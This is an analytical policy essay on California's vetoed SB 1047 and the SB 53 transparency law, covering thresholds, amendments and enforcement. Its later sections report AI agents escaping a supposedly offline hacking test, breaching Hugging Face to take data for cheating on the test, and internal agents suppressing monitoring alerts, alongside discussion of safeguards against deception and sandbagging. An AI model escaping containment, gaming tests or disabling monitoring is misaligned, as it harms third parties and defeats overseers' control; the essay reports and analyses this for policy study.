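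Rules based on use can also affect far more people. They could apply to every hospital, bank, school and employer that adopts AI, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated a handful of developers. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, was also alarmed by an executive order from Newsom that requires would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz quotes him calling it "no way to run a civilized economy". Anyone who opposed the bill because it might slow technology in general therefore had reason to fear what Newsom might sign instead. Carefully drafted rules on use can stay modest, as the one about clinical messages shows, but their burden grows with the number of uses they cover.

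The case for Newsom's view is strongest where a regulator can protect the target of an attack. If the danger is that AI will help someone shut down a water system, the state can require the system to withstand attacks. That protection works whether the attacker uses a large American model, a small one or a Chinese model that California has no practical way to regulate. It also doesn't depend on a size threshold that will soon be out of date. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. According to the governor's office, the agency was already studying threats to energy infrastructure with the companies that build frontier models, and would study water the next year and communications shortly after.

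A size threshold also gives too little weight to context. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group appointed by Newsom published in June 2025, compares the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground. A regulator who knows hospitals may understand an AI system's failures there better than its developer does. Regulating by context works well for accidents and careless use by institutions the state can inspect, but less well for biological weapons, which threaten everyone. Most of the critical harms in SB 1047 involved either criminals, who would ignore a rule on use, or models acting with little human oversight. Protecting infrastructure is also compatible with testing large models, and Newsom gave no reason why signing SB 896 meant vetoing SB 1047.

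### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's third objection was that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He presumably meant a study that measured how quickly dangerous abilities were growing and projected the trend. He did not say what result would justify regulation. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). The California Democrats in Congress who asked for a veto had made the related point that methods for understanding and reducing AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call.

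Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He cited their expertise but not the evidence itself. He gave a better answer to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, saying that people were already trying to commit the kinds of harm the bill covered and that the question was whether large models would make it easier. Kohler and Klaus quote a warning from Anthropic that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. This was evidence about the trend, but it came from a company assessing its own products, and outsiders could not easily check it.

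Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, which already ruled out the strictest standard of evidence. To act before the harm, the state has to rely on tests, theory and comparisons with other technologies. The experts he appointed agreed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma" policymakers face: precautions based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to take any.

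They recommended laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to publish safety information and report incidents, and protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers. SB 1047 contained most of these. Newsom's objection was weak against the parts of the bill that would have given the state more information about the risks, because waiting for enough evidence before requiring disclosure keeps the evidence scarce. His objection was stronger against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a mistaken judgment about that risk could have kept a useful model off the market.

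Kohler and Klaus had drawn a similar lesson nine days after the veto. They wanted future bills to keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose their own methods but the law requires some openness and care. Critics had complained that audits would tie companies to standards that did not exist yet, and they replied that independent checks could help good standards develop. Newsom's experts also adopted the phrase "trust but verify", but their endorsement was not independent, because Klaus belonged to the writing group for their report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of Carnegie, where Klaus worked, was one of the report's three leaders.

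### Whether training computation tracks danger

Many developments in the months after the veto supported Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. That figure covers only the training of the released model. It excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so a newcomer would have needed more than $5.6 million to build the same model from scratch.

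Most of those omissions don't matter for SB 1047, because the bill's dollar test also counted only training computation at rental prices. The low figure is therefore close to the one the test would have used. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, 2.8 million chip-hours come to about 4×10^24 operations, or 4% of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Bommasani and colleagues cite R1 as a sign that developers now need less computation to reach a given level of performance.

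They also describe a shift in computation from training models to producing answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, like R1, improved largely because they used more computation on each answer, but SB 1047 counted only the computation used in training. GPT-5 is another example. Reports after its release said that OpenAI had used less computation to train it than to train the older GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's later, partly speculative estimates put the two models at almost the same level, below the bill's threshold. On either account, OpenAI produced a much better model without a much larger training run.

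The record of dangerous abilities is less favorable to Newsom, because the main warnings so far have not come from the small, specialized models he feared. Bommasani and colleagues list the warnings that developers had published by June 2025. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. Eight months after the veto, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. All three companies' models were general-purpose, and all three companies were among the largest AI developers. The most serious capability findings of 2026 also came first from the largest developers.

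Still, a model from a large developer did not necessarily come from a large training run. Of the three 2025 models, only Claude Opus 4 is among those that Epoch estimates used more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch's range for it extends well below that figure. Epoch places Grok-3 and Grok 4 far above 10^26, but neither is in the expert group's list of warnings. Missing estimates may explain part of this mismatch, because the developers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the leading closed models of 2026 did not disclose how much computation they used. Large companies also have more staff to look for dangerous abilities and more reason to publish what they find, while a small developer that never tests for them will have nothing to report. Biology models are a particular gap, since none that Epoch found came near the bill's computation threshold.

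The usefulness of a size threshold depends partly on how long cheaper models take to catch up. One measure is the gap between the best open and closed models, which was about four months in 2026. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best scores from a year or less earlier. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train, so this lag is better evidence of who can use an ability than of who can create it.

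SB 1047's threshold would have worked better as an early warning than as a lasting barrier. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model that cost $200 million to train, and a developer reproduced it a year later for $20 million, the bill would have required tests of only the first model. Newsom's objection would be correct once the cheaper model existed. Until then, though, the threshold would have covered the dangerous model, and its developer's tests could have given utilities, vaccine makers and legislators some time to prepare for the cheaper copies. They could have done much less if the lag were only four months.

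### What the governor's experts concluded about thresholds

Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the study he thought SB 1047 lacked. Li had publicly opposed the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued its final report on June 17. The report took no position on any particular bill, but one section discussed which developers a law should cover.

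Bommasani and colleagues start from the idea that a threshold should match a law's purpose. A law meant to spare small businesses can use revenue or number of employees, while one meant to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous abilities should base its threshold on those abilities. They compare four kinds of threshold, each with a parallel from another field.

| What the threshold measures | Parallel in existing law | The group's view |
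|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Businesses with 10 employees or fewer need not keep some records of workplace injuries | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models |
| The cost of development, such as training computation | Plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | Should not be used alone |
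| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but experts have not settled which tests to trust |
| The effect on society, such as the number of users | The EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not know how many people use an open model |

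They see advantages in using training computation as a measure. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, developers can estimate it before training, and the companies that run the computers may be able to confirm the figure. But video and text models can need very different amounts, any fixed threshold becomes obsolete as methods improve, and the amount used in training does not indicate how widely people will use a model. Computation also becomes harder to account for as developers use more of it after training and train small models on the output of large ones. They conclude that computation may work best as "an initial filter", an easy way to find developers that deserve a closer look.

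Some people who commented on the draft thought computation thresholds were useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them saw significant flaws. The final report criticized relying on computation alone more harshly than the draft did.

This supported Newsom's complaint about size without adopting his alternative. The group explains that it is hard to base early duties on use or effects because if a developer learns only after release that a law covers its model, it is too late to require precautions during training. Letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them is also a problem, and the group cites New York, where hardly anyone may comply with a law that works this way. Using training computation avoids the first problem and, if cloud companies can check the amount, reduces the second.

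The group described SB 1047's threshold as $100 million in training costs and left out the separate threshold of 10^26 operations. The mistake makes little difference to the group's argument, because both thresholds measure what went into a model. The bill already used computation as a filter in one respect, since the thresholds decided which developers had to test their models, and the results helped decide whether they could release them. But a developer whose tests found nothing alarming would still have had to pay for annual audits and file annual statements. The exemption for models judged safe, which the bill lost in June 2024, was closer to what the experts later recommended.

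The group also wanted regulators to be able to change both a threshold's number and what it measures. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this than SB 1047 did. EU regulators may consider a model's test results, its number of business users and other factors besides computation, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. Under SB 1047, California would have needed a new law to cover a dangerous small model.

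### Reported political motives

Many people did not believe the reasons in the veto message. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had worried about the effect on industry, given in to lobbying or done what he thought would help him run for president. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed to his presidential ambitions, to Andreessen Horowitz's decision to hire a lobbyist close to him, and to reports that the Democratic donor Ron Conway had worked hard to kill the bill. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers saw lobbying and opposition from prominent members of Congress as key factors. These are all inferences about Newsom's motives, and none is backed by a document or a firsthand account of his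 decision.

Newsom gave part of the political explanation himself. At the technology conference on September 17, twelve days before the veto, he said he was concerned about a "chilling effect" and about California's lead in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". He also mentioned innovation in the veto message, but wrote much more about the limits of a size threshold. The message may therefore have understated his concern about California's lead.

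Newsom also had ties to the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but that sum covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Newsom discussed the bill at a conference held by Salesforce, whose chief executive is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. He also told the newspaper that the outcome of such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but the remark does not suggest that he based his decision on a settled view of computation thresholds.

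Other parts of his record fit the theory less well. The same year, he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. In 2022 he had signed a children's privacy law that another technology trade group later sued to block. He was sometimes willing to defy the industry, then, though these laws were meant to protect children and did not threaten California's lead in AI. Piper's prediction that he would veto any stronger bill was never really tested, because the one he signed in 2025 required less of developers. Signing it was consistent with his public statements before the veto that he wanted some regulation of extreme risks as long as California kept its lead.

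## What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 started with the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a proposed public computing service called CalCompute. Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The bill still covered only those two parts at that point, and no senator voted against it.

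The bill grew after the governor's expert group published its final report in June. At about the same time, the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that would make the largest developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). An Assembly committee then added yearly outside audits from 2030 and exempted companies with $100 million or less in annual revenue (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*).

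Much of this changed again within weeks. In late August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. Legislators amended the bill on August 29 and had rewritten it heavily by September 5. A week later it passed the Assembly with 59 votes, and on September 13 the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

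SB 53 got 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had. Its final Senate vote was almost the same as SB 1047's 30 to 9, even though it required much less of developers. The comparison is rough because an election between the two bills changed the membership of both houses.

### What came from the expert report

Wiener presented the July amendments as putting the expert group's recommendations into law. The final text closely follows some of those recommendations and goes against at least one.

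| What the group recommended | What SB 53 does | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about risks and safeguards | Developers publish safety frameworks and reports on new models | Most of the way, though developers choose the standards |
| Required incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | The state accepts both | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Attention to the risk a model adds beyond existing technology | Excludes risks from information already public in similar form | Adopted |
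| Whistleblower protection that can cover dangers as well as lawbreaking | Protects reports of serious dangers, but only by staff who work on such risks | Part of the way |
| Independent evaluation | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | A small step |
| Thresholds that the state can update | A state department recommends changes to the legislature each year | Part of the way |
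| Caution about thresholds based on the size of the developer | Most duties depend on the developer's revenue | Rejected |

The committee added the revenue test to avoid burdening startups. According to Bennett, Anthropic had recently mentioned the original $100 million figure in its proposal for transparency rules. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million.

### Which developers have which duties

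The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. Such a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other training the developer does later, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training in stages, as it might have done under SB 1047.

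SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so more companies will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. But most of its requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model isn't a frontier developer unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

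| Duty or consequence | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Respect whistleblower rights and tell covered employees about them | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
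| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety complaints | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Even a very small company would have to report an incident if it trained a frontier model, but official and industry summaries often obscured this. The California Legislature's floor analysis mentioned only large developers when it described incident reports. CalChamber and two other trade groups wrote that the bill covered models above the threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue.

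If that company hid the incident, it would violate SB 53 but owe no civil penalty under it, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Employees could still sue over retaliation, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place.

The basic transparency report need only include the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

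The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it responds to incidents, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

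Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The July draft would have made developers publish these assessments on their websites.

### Catastrophes and incidents

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

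SB 53's definition is narrower than SB 1047's definition of "critical harm", and not only because it requires more damage. The $600 million attack on California's power grid in the earlier example would have been a critical harm under SB 1047, but the damage is too small to count under SB 53. Even if the attack caused $2 billion in damage, it would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, because people carried it out and the model only advised them. The July draft had included models that "assist in a cyberattack".

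The definition of a critical safety incident also shrank. In July, any unauthorized access to a model's weights would have counted, and so would the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The final law has four categories:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
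- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrably and materially raises catastrophic risk.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident. Neither deadline would then apply, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft.

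### From reasonable care to a company's own promises

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 was stricter on most points, but the two also work differently.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computation, plus very large fine-tuning runs | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
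| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No general duty; large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Power to block release | A ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which the attorney general could ask a court to enforce | No ban, and no clause letting the attorney general seek an injunction against a release |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down models they controlled | No requirement |
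| Audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Cloud operators | Checks on customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model | No duties |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of computation cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |
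| Oversight body | Government Operations Agency and a Board of Frontier Models, with power to change the computation thresholds | No new regulator; the Department of Technology advises the legislature |

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and that the model's safeguards are easy to remove. Under SB 1047, releasing the model would have been illegal if a court found that it posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the company's safety plan said.

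Under SB 53, whether a company can release a model it has found dangerous depends on the company's own safety framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, the release breaks the law. If the framework says the company will weigh the danger against the benefits case by case, the company can release the model, provided it publishes an honest summary of what it found. It could also loosen the framework first and publish its reasons within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September version, stressed that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose.

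Developers have the same incentive to promise little as they would have had under SB 1047, but SB 53 doesn't tell courts to compare a weak plan with competitors' plans. It leaves that comparison to customers, journalists and legislators. In the law's findings, the legislature wrote that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this a duty. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and an injured person could use a broken promise in a published framework as evidence.

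SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because its penalties don't depend on harm or an imminent risk. A large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework can owe up to $1 million, even if the model is harmless. It can also owe a penalty for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable.

The amount is small for the companies that would pay it. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $13.9 million for the smallest model in the earlier example. A company could commit several violations at once under SB 53, but it would probably worry more about the publicity than the fines.

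### The threshold Newsom had criticized

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom objected that a size threshold would miss smaller, specialized models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and goes further in leaving out specialized models. A very large model built only for biology could have been a covered model under SB 1047, but it may not be general enough to count as a foundation model under SB 53. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and SB 53 does not either.

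The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation "may be needed at that time". From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any update requires another bill.

One defense of Newsom is that the threshold has a different role in SB 53. It determined who could be banned from releasing a model under SB 1047, but now it mostly determines who has to publish documents and report incidents. A crude test does less damage here, since a company covered unnecessarily loses some staff time but can still release its model. His experts had also suggested using computation as a first filter. SB 53 also gives the state information about how risks are developing, which partly addresses his complaint about evidence.

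That defense works for models the threshold covers by mistake, but not for the ones it misses. Newsom had warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, and a weaker law with the same gap ought to worry him at least as much. So he was inconsistent about whom a law should cover, though he may have been consistent about how much it should demand. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* calls it surprising how closely the principles in his experts' report matched the bill he had vetoed, which also suggests that the threshold was never the main obstacle.

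In a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Newsom said the new law showed California could protect communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. He also called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### Who took which side in 2025

Anthropic, which had only cautiously favored SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. In its letter to the committee, the company said the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

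In SB 53, the legislature granted four requests from Anthropic that it had turned down in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules. But the bill does not create the liability for defective safety plans that Anthropic had also proposed.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. Encode AI (2025) praised the July amendments for turning expert recommendations into law. Supporters on the September list included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Service Employees International Union's California branch, Common Sense Media and the University of California. The university stood to gain as the preferred host for CalCompute, although the plan depends on funding from the legislature.

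Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other business associations opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed by name as supporters or opponents. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions after the latest changes to the bill.

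CalChamber and its allies complained that SB 53 ignored small developers. They cited DeepSeek and the governor's experts to argue that a small company can build a dangerous model, and said the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. A year earlier, CalChamber had publicized a poll that described SB 1047 as a threat to small startups. The two complaints are compatible if a law sorts companies by risk, but there was no agreed way to measure that risk before training. The law the groups asked for would have covered more companies than SB 53 does.

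They also wanted the bill to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that outsiders have substantially modified. The final text leaves this unclear. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a court might or might not count an outsider's modified copy of an open-weight model as one of them.

### What the September amendments removed

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said in a September interview that he could not recall many of the details. Winshell (2025) argued in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that safety and liability provisions in the bill had been traded away after industry lobbying.

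The audits were the largest loss. In July, Bennett compared a developer that checks itself to a student grading their own exam, and argued that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described audits as the "verify" half of the experts' "trust but verify". Removing the audits makes no practical difference before 2030, when the first were due, and the legislature could restore them by then. But it takes away a reason to build an auditing industry in the meantime.

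The whistleblower protections also became narrower. The July draft protected all employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. The final law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover outside specialists whom a company hires to attack its model and find weaknesses. Winshell made this the main complaint of a second article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

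"Illusion" is too strong a word for the protections given to employees who do qualify. They can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law and the model is below the computation threshold. If they show that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them without the report. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues and award legal fees to employees who win.

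California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. If an ordinary engineer reports that a large developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, the general law should apply, because skipping the test violates SB 53. The engineer has much less protection for reporting a danger that isn't in the framework.

The final law cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but raised the maximum for minor violations. In the July draft, the $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The maximum for an accidental late filing that endangered nobody was $10,000, and a developer could avoid the fine for a first violation by fixing the problem within 30 days. The final law has a single $1 million maximum and no grace period, though the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation. CalChamber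 objected that this could mean a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

The cuts to audits and whistleblower coverage make each other worse. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and outsiders can't see much of that work. With no auditor to check and no special protection for hired testers, the state will depend heavily on a small number of safety employees to learn that a company has violated its framework.

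## What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to follow such plans.

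*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a disagreement over when the plan called for extra safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require them and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when the rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model.

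OpenAI conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

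If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million per violation, even though nobody had been hurt. Good faith would not have been a complete defense, because SB 53 excuses false statements made by honest mistake but not a failure to follow the plan. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the plan before the release and publishing its reasons. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so other developers got no guidance on how a court would read an unclear promise.

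### What outsiders could check

Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety plans before SB 53 existed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared such plans in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Every plan it studied listed abilities that would call for stronger precautions, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The developers had also committed to testing for those abilities and protecting model weights from theft. A company that published a framework in 2026 was therefore not necessarily doing anything new, though it could now face a penalty for failing to follow that framework.

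Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public doesn't see them. The office and the attorney general must start publishing yearly anonymized summaries in 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Until then, a low number of known incidents could mean that few happened, that few met the law's definition, or that companies failed to report them.

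*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, had warned that the state would have no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, employee tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law he had signed "does a little, not enough." The Midas Project's complaint fits the prediction about enforcement, since an outside group made it by comparing OpenAI's plan with its safety report.

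Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and believe it gives the government power to verify companies' claims. That view is generous, since the bill lost its audit requirement before it passed. But they also say California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be.

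Several contributors to the report have a stake in its findings. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The report says all three did their work on it before they moved. Cuéllar and Ian Klaus also helped write the 2025 report that recommended "trust but verify," so the newer report's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

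### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The test used agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. They then used other flaws and credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test.

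The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days afterward. It disclosed the breach publicly on July 21.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident.

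| What SB 53 counts as an incident | What happened in July | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | The agents took information from another company, with no reported injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | An attack without human oversight is the right kind of event, but there were no reports of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage | No |
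| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and demonstrably and materially raises catastrophic risk | The agents got around controls during a hacking test | Arguable |

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for a report, which would mean OpenAI had no duty to report it.

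The fourth category, which doesn't require an injury, could support the other answer. The test measured hacking, so it was arguably not "designed to provoke" deception of OpenAI. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody had directed. But escaping through a software flaw is not necessarily deception, and taking information to cheat on a test doesn't show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

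OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A model that hides its activity from its developer during ordinary work fits the fourth category better than one that escapes from a test. The state would still have to show that the behavior raised catastrophic risk.

It is also unclear whether the models involved were above SB 53's computation threshold. OpenAI does not publish how much computation its newer models used, and a prototype still in training might not have reached the threshold yet.

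SB 1047 would probably have required a report, if the models had met its thresholds, because agents acting on their own had broken into another company's systems. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and accepting a narrower law. But a duty to report might have changed little in this case, since Hugging Face already knew about the attack and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The duty would have mattered more for losses of control that had no outside victim to notice them.

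OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if its framework promised secure test environments and it did not provide them. It could then owe a penalty even though it had no incident to report.

The policy institute LawAI noted in August that Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had also disclosed, within a few weeks, serious failures to contain agents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the companies' breakouts triggered California's law.

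### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

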